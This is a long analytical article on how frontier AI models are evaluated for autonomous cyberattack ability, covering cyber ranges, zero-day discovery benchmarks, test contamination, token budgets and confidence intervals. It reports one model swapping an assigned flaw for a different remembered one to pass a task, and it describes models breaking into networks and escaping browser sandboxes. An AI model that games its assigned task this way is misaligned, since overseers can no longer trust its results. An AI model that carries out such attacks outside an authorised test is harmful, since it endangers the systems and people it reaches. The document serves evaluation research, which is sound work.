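The agents started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. They could reach the network but had no login credentials. Their goal was to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research part of the network. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows stores instead of the password, and an attacker who has it can often log in without knowing the password. An agent succeeded only if it produced the correct hash, so there is little room to dispute the score.

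AISI told the agents the goal but gave them no hints. It ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up help or send anything outside the range. AISI also monitored their actions separately to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
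|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Counting that run as a failure would lower the model's success rate to 92%. Both models otherwise had a 100% success rate, so we can't tell from success rates whether GPT-6.2 Astra is the better attacker. They did differ in time and cost, and the newer model finished in a little over a third of the time. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took almost three times as long.

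Both models cost roughly $10 an hour to run, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. At the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues used to price expert labour, $168 would pay for about 40 minutes of a specialist's time. The $168 covers only the tokens, at OpenAI's public prices, and none of the other work a real attack involves.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every completed run, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released only two months earlier, in July, and had no successes. Before April, no public model had completed even The Last Ones, and AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved through 2026.

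### How the agents worked

When the agents met a service that resisted attack, they formed hypotheses about how it behaved, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built their own tools and repaired ones that did not work. According to Help Net Security, this drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals, and cryptography. AISI said it had seen nothing like this on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

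Part of the change may come from the range. An agent can get through The Last Ones by finding weaknesses that AISI planted, so it has little need to do its own research, but it can't get through Zero Energy that way. A fair comparison would look at what GPT-5.6 Sol did on Zero Energy. If it ran similar experiments but did them less well, the newer models improved by degrees. If it kept trying standard techniques until it ran out of time or tokens, the newer models had learned to work in a different way.

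Whichever is right, this behaviour matters for defenders. Closing known weaknesses protects a company against known techniques, but it is less effective against an attacker that studies a particular system for 15 hours and works out a new technique.

### A better starting point than intended

AISI intended the agents to start outside the company's internal network and break into its exposed machines first. But a mistake in the router's settings let an agent make its connections look internal and reach internal services and domain controllers, the servers that check users' passwords. AISI's review had missed the mistake, Diario TI reports.

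The agents therefore started from what AISI calls "assumed compromise", though they had no passwords. Security professionals often begin tests of real companies from a similar position because they assume a determined attacker will eventually get some foothold, for example by tricking an employee. Starting there is a sensible way to test the inner defences, but the runs were not complete attacks from the internet and don't show whether either Astra model could have broken into the company from outside. Mathur reports that in the next version AISI will test starting positions inside and outside the network separately.

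The mistake does not explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably worked on the same faulty network, and if so, access to the internal services was not enough for it to succeed. The Astra models still had to get from no credentials to the research network's main administrator account.

However, it complicates the claim that the network was secure. The NCSC had reviewed the design, but AISI made a mistake when building it. Real companies make this sort of error too, and attackers look for it. So the result is good evidence about a carefully designed network with an ordinary mistake in it, but weaker evidence about one that works exactly as designed.

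### Missing protections and missing defenders

AISI also had to turn off virtualisation-based security, a Windows feature that protects part of a computer's memory even from administrators. One component, Credential Guard, keeps password hashes in that protected memory. These features did not work well inside the range, where virtual machines ran inside other virtual machines.

The absence of Credential Guard could matter in a test whose goal is a password hash. Credential Guard would not have protected the master copy of the hashes on a domain controller, but it can stop an attacker from collecting hashes on one machine to use on the next. How much its absence helped the agents depends on whether they moved through the network that way. A run with Credential Guard switched on would show this more reliably than inference from the existing runs.

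The machines also lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards, so they were at least ten weeks out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. An agent might have used flaws that a more careful company would already have fixed. This is a shortcoming in a network meant to represent good practice, though many organisations take longer than ten weeks to update their systems.

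Zero Energy's largest omission was a security team. The agents faced some resistance from automated endpoint protection, which The Last Ones had lacked, but no person or other AI system responded to what they did. AISI had announced in April that it wanted to simulate both endpoint detection and real-time response, and Zero Energy includes only the first.

Defenders could change the outcome by responding, because the attacks were slow. In the median run, GPT-6.2 Astra spent more than 15 hours on the network and GPT-6 Astra spent almost two days. An agent experimenting with unfamiliar services tends to cause errors and unusual traffic, and a team that noticed these could disconnect it before it finished. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that such attacks would be detectable but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. A run of just over five hours could start after staff go home and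 finish before they return.

The evaluation does not show that the models could have avoided detection, and GPT-6 Astra's weaker results on Irregular's evasion challenges give some reason to doubt that they could. However, an agent has no reason to avoid detection in a test that does not penalize being detected. Evaluators could learn more by telling the agent that detection ends the run and enforcing that rule.

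Zero Energy also differs from real networks in other ways, some of which make an attack easier and some harder. The simulated network was small and had no cloud services, although most organisations now rely on cloud providers to manage their users' identities. A typical company network would have both defences and targets that Zero Energy lacks. The range had no real users, so the agents had nobody to deceive and no careless passwords to exploit, but they also had no everyday activity to hide in. It also had none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in most companies and usually make an attacker's work easier.

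Haigh weighed these differences and concluded that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He based this on the test and on the NCSC's knowledge of how poorly many organisations protect themselves. He did not say how large the share might be.

### Why AISI calls the result a minimum

AISI nevertheless describes its findings as a lower limit on what the models can do. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human directing the agent could improve the results, and AISI did not try to find the best combination. Engadget also quotes AISI as saying the "novel behavior" it observed suggests capabilities beyond those it reported.

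These reasons are sound, but they all concern the attacker. The router mistake, the disabled protections and the absent security team may each have made the target easier to attack. The result is therefore a minimum only for what the models can do to this network under these conditions. If those faults were corrected and a security team were on duty, the success rate on a similar network could be lower than 100%, even with a better scaffold.

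GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on this network. A model with a 78% success rate would have only a 5% chance of doing that, so Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher. But because all 12 attempts were on the same network, they do not show how often the model would succeed on others with comparable defences. Measuring that would require many networks, which is expensive when one takes five months to build.

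### More scenarios with CyScenarioBench

Irregular's CyScenarioBench is broader because it uses several attack scenarios. Irregular says the benchmark tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including planning, adapting and recovering when an intermediate step fails. The score is the average success rate across them, so a model cannot score well by mastering a single network.

On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, completed none of the scenarios, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%. Like AISI's results, these scores show that models improved quickly at multi-stage attacks during the year. The improvement was less complete than on Zero Energy, where the success rate rose from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra still failed about two in five attempts.

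Averaging partly explains the difference. Results on a single network can jump suddenly, because a model that learns to get past the network's hardest obstacle may then succeed every time. Averaging over several scenarios smooths out these jumps, since a model will usually solve some scenarios before others.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra did better on AISI's hardest range than on Irregular's scenarios. Zero Energy may suit it better, because the range let an agent work for days with no deadline and no penalty for failed experiments. Good timing, which GPT-5.3 Codex lacked on CyScenarioBench, matters less when an agent can wait and the network has no security team. The two organisations may also have allowed different amounts of computing. The 59% is a reason not to assume that GPT-6 Astra would succeed on any network as consistently as it did on AISI's.

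## Testing against real software with no planted flaw

A test with a planted flaw always has a solution, but an attacker examining a finished product can't be sure that one exists. Evaluators can get closer to real conditions by using flaws that people have already found in real products, but these usually come with public descriptions and fixes, so a model may have read the answer during training. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark built to avoid both problems by giving models current products and leaving them to find a way to break in themselves.

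### Known flaws, recent flaws and open search

Tests on real software differ mainly in how much people already know about the flaw. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the agent receives the flawed source code, its fix, a short description and debugging tools, but no example of an exploit. ExploitGym is larger, with 869 challenges in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and the agent also receives an input that triggers each flaw. Tests built on known flaws are easy to repeat and give every model the same problems, but part of the score may come from the model remembering the flaws.

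Evaluators can reduce the role of memory by choosing flaws that became public only after the model's training cutoff. The agent still starts with a description of the flaw, so the test measures exploitation rather than discovery. The test also becomes outdated quickly, because the next model's training data may include the same flaws.

In an open search, the evaluator gives the model a product and a goal but plants no flaw. Success shows that the model can both find and exploit a weakness, but failure, as on AISI's Zero Energy range, may only mean that there was no practical way in.

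### Contamination in ExploitBench

ExploitBench divides an exploit into 16 capabilities. They range from reaching the flawed code, through crashing the program and reading or changing its memory, to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any instructions. A model gets five attempts at each flaw and receives full marks if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution. Otherwise, its score is the share of the 16 capabilities it demonstrated across the five attempts.

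GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. But OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the results. In one task, GPT-6 Astra received the description and fix for a flaw, CVE-2023-6702, and failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to run code. This takes some skill, but the task was meant to test whether the model could exploit the flaw it was given. ExploitGym guards against this by having an AI judge confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw.

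OpenAI then built a replacement from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra's training data ends on 30 April, so it could not have seen these disclosures in training. Each published score is the share of attempts that achieved code execution. The security vendor Penligent reproduces the figures from OpenAI's September launch, and Infobae reports those from the later GPT-6.2 system card.

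| OpenAI release | Model | Attempts achieving code execution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra launch | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra launch | GPT-6 Astra | 39.0% |
| GPT-6.2 system card | GPT-6 Astra | 31.5% |
| GPT-6.2 system card | GPT-6.2 Sol | 50.5% |
| GPT-6.2 system card | GPT-6.2 Astra | 53.5% |

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ. All five percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit ten attempts at each of the 20 flaws. If OpenAI ran the test that way, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 78 times out of 200 in the first set of results and 63 times in the second. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine at most, so a change in the set-up may be responsible. OpenAI's September results used Daybreak Blue access, a less restricted configuration for approved defenders, and the later ones may have used different settings. OpenAI also cautions that its comparison scores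 for older models can come from later versions of those models.

It is therefore safest to compare models within one release, where GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 3.4 times GPT-5.6 Sol's, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 1.7 times GPT-6 Astra's. Sol did worse despite using more tokens. Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, puts Sol's peak at around 12% with nearly 140,000 tokens, and GPT-6 Astra's at nearly 40% with about 75,000. If GPT-6.2 Astra's training data runs into the summer of 2026, some of its score may come from recall.

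Much of GPT-6 Astra's fall from 100% to 39% could come from a difference in scoring rather than from contamination. ExploitBench gives full marks if any of five attempts works, while the rebuilt test's published figure is the success rate across all attempts. A model with a 39% chance of solving each flaw on a single attempt would have a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five. Some flaws are harder than others, which would lower that figure. The newer flaws may also be harder than the old ones, which could explain part of the fall. OpenAI could separate these effects by publishing the success rate per attempt on both sets.

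Writing private test material is another way to avoid contamination. In SRE-Bench, models reverse-engineer 262 program files derived from 19 privately developed programs. But a private benchmark won't necessarily stay difficult for longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### How FrontierCyber works

During the rebuilt ExploitBench test, GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days and used them in an attack, although OpenAI had supplied it with known flaws. FrontierCyber is designed to measure this kind of discovery.

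Each challenge gives an agent a real system, such as a phone, a router or a database, with a fixed starting position and goal. In one, the agent controls a phone app with no special permissions and must copy a file from the Downloads folder. In another, the agent must build a web page that runs code of its choosing when a browser opens the page. Irregular does not tell the agent which part of the system to attack. On the phone challenge, models listed the system components that might have the access they needed, reverse-engineered the most promising ones and searched them for a flaw.

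Irregular verifies success with a hidden flag, as in a capture-the-flag task. This works whichever route the agent takes, so the evaluators don't need to know a route in advance.

Evaluators also look for partial progress. For example, they install an app with a distinctive name on a phone and ask the agent to attack through the browser. A browser has no legitimate way to detect which other apps are on the phone, so if the name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the goal. Human experts review attempts when automated checks are inconclusive.

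A challenge's difficulty is harder to establish without a planted flaw. Irregular predicts it from features such as the programming language, how closely security researchers have already examined the code, the agent's starting privileges, the strength of the defences and the likely number of steps. It then sorts the challenges into four bands, from Easy to Elite, and checks the predictions against models' results.

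### What the difficulty bands show

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular reported these success rates by band:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If the predictions were accurate, success would fall from each difficulty band to the next. For GPT-5.6 Sol, success rose slightly from Easy to Hard. GPT-6 Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the others, but it did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

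The reversal between Medium and Hard may be due to chance. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals fit a suite of roughly 40 Easy, 100 Medium and 80 Hard challenges, though rounding makes these sizes uncertain. With so few challenges, a nine-point gap could easily arise even if the Hard ones were no easier than the Medium ones. But if the difficulty predictions were accurate, scores should have fallen clearly from Medium to Hard, and neither model's did.

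The features Irregular uses to rate difficulty may be poor guides to what is hard for a model. For instance, years of scrutiny usually make a product harder to attack, but a model may notice something that every human reviewer missed. An Easy challenge may also have no practical solution. And since the suite combines systems with different goals, a model could use one serious flaw in a single product to solve several challenges, perhaps in different bands. We therefore can't infer much about how skilled an attacker a model could replace from the fact that it solves Hard challenges. Irregular advises judging capability from the whole suite rather than from any one challenge.

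The Elite results fit the predictions better, but the band had only seven challenges. A model that could solve 35% of challenges like these would still have a 5% chance of failing all seven. GPT-6 Astra's failures suggest that Elite challenges are harder for it than Hard ones, but don't show that it can't solve them.

GPT-6.2 Astra did not solve the hardest challenges either. Infobae reports that 15 remained unsolved and that no model broke into a fully protected target. GPT-6.2 Astra did find new zero-days, including one that let a malicious app read private data without permission on a popular mobile operating system. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reads Irregular's results as showing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

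On the rebuilt ExploitBench, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than its predecessor. The newer model may have improved at exploiting flaws it already knows about but not at finding them. Irregular's suite also changes over time, which makes small improvements hard to detect.

### Two findings about hardened targets

Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, meaning one with strong, current protections. But the system card that reports this also describes OpenAI's own tests, in which the model broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI cited those attacks when it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, the highest in its risk framework.

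The two evaluations differed in several ways:

| | Irregular's FrontierCyber | OpenAI's expert-led tests |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 226 challenges on many products | Widely used software, including a browser and an operating-system kernel |
| Material supplied | Depends on the challenge | Source code, working builds and research tools |
| Internet | No public access | Web access |
| Effort | Budget set for each challenge | Up to 64 subagents working for the main agent |
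| Browser result | Code execution with the sandbox disabled | Code execution outside the sandbox |

Much of the difference between the browser results comes from the sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. In Irregular's test, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code. But Irregular had switched off the sandbox for that challenge, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape it. In OpenAI's test, the model both ran code and escaped the sandbox, and its attack worked when the browser opened a web page file.

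OpenAI's model first succeeded against a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the build they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public product. They asked the model to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The experts had agreed not to suggest research ideas, and OpenAI describes the work as autonomous. However, the experts did tell the model that its attack needed to work on a different build, and it already had a working exploit to adapt. The test does not show whether the model would have succeeded if it had started with the official release.

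The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours, but the agent started from a more favourable position because it already had an ordinary user account, which it used to gain full control of the machine. An outside attacker would first have to get such an account or find another way to run code on the machine. OpenAI's two descriptions of the attack differ slightly. Its announcement described several flaws combined into one attack, but according to the system card, published two days later, the model found several flaws and needed only one to complete the attack.

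Both sets of findings can be true. OpenAI showed that GPT-6 Astra can defeat strong protections on at least some products when it has the source code, a lot of computing power and a day or two. Irregular's results suggest that the model does not do this reliably across different products. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI describes two successes but doesn't say how many targets it tried in total or how often the model succeeded, so readers can't tell how common such successes are.

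Irregular's evidence is the better guide to how often such attacks succeed, but it may understate what a well-funded attacker could do because Irregular limited internet access and effort. Running OpenAI's setup, with its 64 subagents, on Irregular's Elite challenges would show whether effort explains the difference. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's tests because it has withheld the product names, which is reasonable given that people may still be using vulnerable versions.

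### Reporting the flaws

When an open search succeeds, the evaluator has a working attack on software that people use. Evaluators usually respond with coordinated disclosure, reporting the flaw privately and withholding the details while the maintainers prepare a fix. For example, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI researchers had used a specialised model to find two flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine to escape Chrome's sandbox. Google fixed the problem and gave it a public number, CVE-2026-15903.

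Whoever finds a flaw has to confirm that it is real and new, and the maintainers have to reproduce it, fix it and get the fix to users. The number of reports is growing quickly. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. OpenAI said the model had also built exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

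International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of the 948 kernel flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, so at least 284 of the unknown flaws were not in that group. Work on other fixes was still in progress. The same outlet notes that independent verification is limited. The Firefox results have stronger support, because Mozilla itself rated the flaws as high severity, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla has released fixes for many of them.

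Counts like these are strong evidence that a model can find flaws, but they don't compare models well. They depend on how long each model searched, which products it examined and how many flaws developers had already fixed after earlier searches. A later model might find fewer flaws in Firefox because Mozilla had fixed those 81.

FrontierCyber has the same problem on a smaller scale. Once a vendor discloses a flaw, a model that finds it again may only have read about it. The old attack also stops working once users install the fix. Irregular therefore compares models only when it tests them at the same time and on the same "snapshot", a dated version of the whole suite.

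GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%, in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and 34 of 226, or 15%, on the snapshot used for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra solved 38% on that same snapshot, about two and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. Comparing the 38% with GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier 10% would make the improvement look fourfold.

A flaw can start to become public just before a test. In one challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol had to escape from a sandboxed program. It looked through the program's public source code and noticed a fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began, which the installed version did not yet have. The agent worked out what the fix was for and completed its attack five hours after the fix appeared. Users had to wait four days for a release that included it. The fix helped the agent find the flaw, but an attacker could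 have used it in the same way to attack anyone running the program during those four days.

Evaluators can keep an old version of a product to test models on its flaws. The test is still fair for a model whose training data ends before a flaw became public, provided the model cannot look the flaw up. OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench relies on the same principle. Evaluators need a new set of flaws to test a model trained on later data.

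## Setting compute limits and the number of runs

Evaluators must also decide how long each attempt may run and how many attempts to make. Both decisions affect the result, as does the scaffold.

A score therefore measures how a model performs with a particular token budget, scaffold and number of attempts. Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's best performance, for example by raising the budget, improving the scaffold or rewording the instructions. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, and evaluators can never be certain they have found the best set-up.

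### Longer attempts

Inference compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the computing its developer used to train it. Inference scaling is the improvement in the model's performance that comes from using more inference compute.

Letting agents work longer on cyber tests used to mostly add cost and improve results little, because the agents lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make productive use of compute budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

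Each organisation tested older and newer models on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, compared with the 30 turns that Google DeepMind had given Gemini 2.0 Flash. AISI also used compaction, which replaces the older parts of an agent's record with a summary so that the agent can continue when the full record is too long for it to read. All the models did better with more tokens, but the newer ones gained more. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

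In AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. Single attempts were still cheap, at about $10 on average and never more than $60 at the 50-million limit, and the expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

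The effect also appears on whole networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models on The Last Ones and an industrial range. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the person running the agent. The 59% is probably a relative increase in steps completed. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, and a 59% increase would bring that to 15.6, close to the 16 that AISI later reported.

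On that reading, Opus 4.6 completed nearly six more steps when its budget was ten times larger. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released 18 months earlier, averaged 1.7 steps, about eight fewer than Opus 4.6. An attacker could therefore get much of the benefit of 18 months of model development by paying for longer runs.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) examines when extra tokens stop helping. It counts a model as levelled off if, at the end of the test, its score was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models had levelled off at 50 million tokens, so all ten scores are lower limits. On the cyber range The Last Ones, two of five models had levelled off by 100 million tokens: Sonnet 4.5, which seems to have reached the limit of its ability, and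 the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was already completing most of the range.

Extra tokens don't help with every kind of work. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that agents gain most from extra tokens when they can check their own work, as they often can in hacking, for example by testing whether a stolen password works.

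### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can also divide a token budget among several attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. They did not test this on cyber tasks, but they did test it on TerminalBench, which involves fairly similar work at a computer's command line. Dividing 10 million tokens among ten attempts raised the average success rate on TerminalBench from 66% to 72%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the rate rose from 42% to 61%.

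Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget into several attempts, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short attempts than with one long one. Some long attacks may be impossible to complete in a short attempt. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who set the limit at 10 million could have run it hundreds of times and concluded that the models couldn't finish it.

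### How the limit changes the trend

AISI's published doubling time of 4.7 months came from runs limited to 2.5 million tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, a post from the summer of 2026, AISI recalculated its time horizons with larger token budgets. For one recent model, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models at the time, it lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

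The trend also became about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year. For example, if horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would double them every 2.9 months, and they would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

A low token limit understates progress because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, from any of 11 models, and compared its token count with the time a human would need. It did the same for 211 of METR's software tasks. Tasks that would take a human twice as long needed roughly 60% to 100% more tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the newest models' scores most because those models could have solved them.

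Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models use more compute. They may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, or their compute may cost more relative to paying a human for the same task. In AISI's data, larger tasks seem to account for a good part of the increase. If so, hacking with a model may stay cheap compared with hiring an expert, even as the attacks get longer.

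The direction of AISI's result is well supported, but the figure of 60% is less certain. A horizon of 14 hours is longer than the longest task in the suite, which takes a human 12 hours. AISI fitted the horizons with a penalised logistic curve, which discourages extreme values when a model rarely fails. The estimate at the top of the range therefore depends partly on the chosen penalty.

### Choosing between a low limit and a high one

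A fixed low limit, such as 2.5 million tokens, keeps tests cheap and lets evaluators compare new models with old ones under the same conditions. It also shows what someone with little money could do. But a well-funded attacker would use more tokens, so evaluators need a high limit to estimate what such an attacker could achieve. As token prices fall, more people will be able to afford the high limit.

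A research note from METR (2026) suggests that a plain score is good enough when extra spending barely changes it. When spending changes the score a lot, as it clearly does in cyber tests, the measure has to account for it.

Evaluators can use the same runs to score agents at different token limits. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. They counted the run as a success at every limit above that number and a failure at every limit below it. One set of runs with a 50-million-token limit therefore gives scores at 2.5 million, 10 million and any other limit up to 50 million. This assumes that agents work the same way whatever the limit, but an agent that knew it had few tokens might take more shortcuts.

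The best approach is therefore to run each model to a high limit, publish the whole curve and use one fixed point on it to track progress. The main difficulty is that evaluators would have to rerun older models they tested only at a low limit, which costs money and may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

Evaluators still have to decide how high to set the compute limit. Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time when each attempt costs $1, 25% of the time at $5 and 40% of the time at $20. The cost per success is $50, $20 and $50 respectively. It falls at first because very short attempts rarely succeed, and rises later because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

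An attacker may not want the cheapest success if a failed attempt would alert the target. Otherwise, four $5 attempts are better than one $20 attempt, because they cost the same in total and have a higher chance of producing at least one success (68%, if the attempts are independent). An average over many tasks also hides tasks like The Last Ones, which models solve only in long runs. AISI is instead trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows. That is a better basis for a safety test because it is meant to find everything the model can do within the evaluator's budget.

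### What a report should state

Many published results leave out information readers need to interpret them. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including developers' own documents, that reported scores on the five non-cyber benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 omitted the token budget and 34 omitted the number of times the model attempted each task.

A report on a cyber evaluation should state:

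- the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting and whether its safeguards were on
- the scaffold, the tools and any compaction
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and whether the token limit includes the text the model reads
- whether the agent could submit several answers and learn whether each was correct
- the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and whether the score is an average or counts any success
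- how many attempts ended because they reached a limit, and whether the score was still rising there
- the number of successes, with an interval showing the uncertainty

Most of this fits in a sentence or two. For example, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 26% to 88%.

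### What a few runs can show

That interval is wide because ten runs provide little information. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. In the exact version, the lower end is the success rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a result at least this bad would occur only 2.5% of the time.

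| Result | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

A perfect score is less conclusive than it seems. A model would need 72 successes without a failure to raise the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate to 95%. Complete failure is also weak evidence of safety, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still succeed in almost a third of later ones. After five failures in five attempts, the upper end of the interval is 52%.

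Comparing models is hard with only 10 runs of each. On The Last Ones, the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10. An approximate 95% interval for the difference in success rates extends from 12 percentage points in favour of the earlier checkpoint to 60 in favour of the later one, so the later checkpoint could be no better or much better. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

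Running that many is feasible for an important decision, since 42 runs would cost about $18,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. But a developer may not need a precise comparison. Three completed runs were enough to show that the earlier checkpoint could take over the network, and a developer deciding whether to strengthen its safeguards could act on that result alone.

### More runs or more networks

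These intervals apply only to the network tested. More runs on that network narrow them but provide almost no information about other networks.

Suppose a model's average success rate across a certain type of company network is 50%, and its rates on individual networks have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The table shows the standard error of the estimated average when evaluators choose networks at random.

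| Networks | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 33 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 30 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 16 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 points |

Doing ten times as many runs on a single network barely reduces the error, while spreading ten runs over ten networks halves it. Evaluators with a fixed compute budget should therefore prefer new networks to more repeats, although building a network costs far more than running a model on it. They still need some repeats, because with one run per network they can't tell whether a failure came from a difficult network or bad luck.

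### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model separates these two kinds of variation. AISI has developed one framework for this, called HiBayES, and uses a similar approach in its newer software. For results that are either successes or failures, a simple version is:

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = m + uᵢ

Here pᵢ is the model's chance of success on task i, m is its general ability across the tasks, and uᵢ is how much easier or harder task i is than usual. The uᵢ values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, so a large s means the model's chances differ greatly between tasks. Each run on task i succeeds at random with probability pᵢ. The calculation estimates m, s and every pᵢ together.

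The estimate for each task also depends on the model's results on the other tasks. If a model succeeds in both of its attempts at a task, the calculation moves its estimated success rate from 100% towards its results on the other tasks. After 50 successes in 50 attempts, the other tasks would have much less influence. With only one network, however, the data contain almost no information about s, so any prediction for other networks depends on what the evaluators assumed beforehand.

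### Stopping when the estimate is good enough

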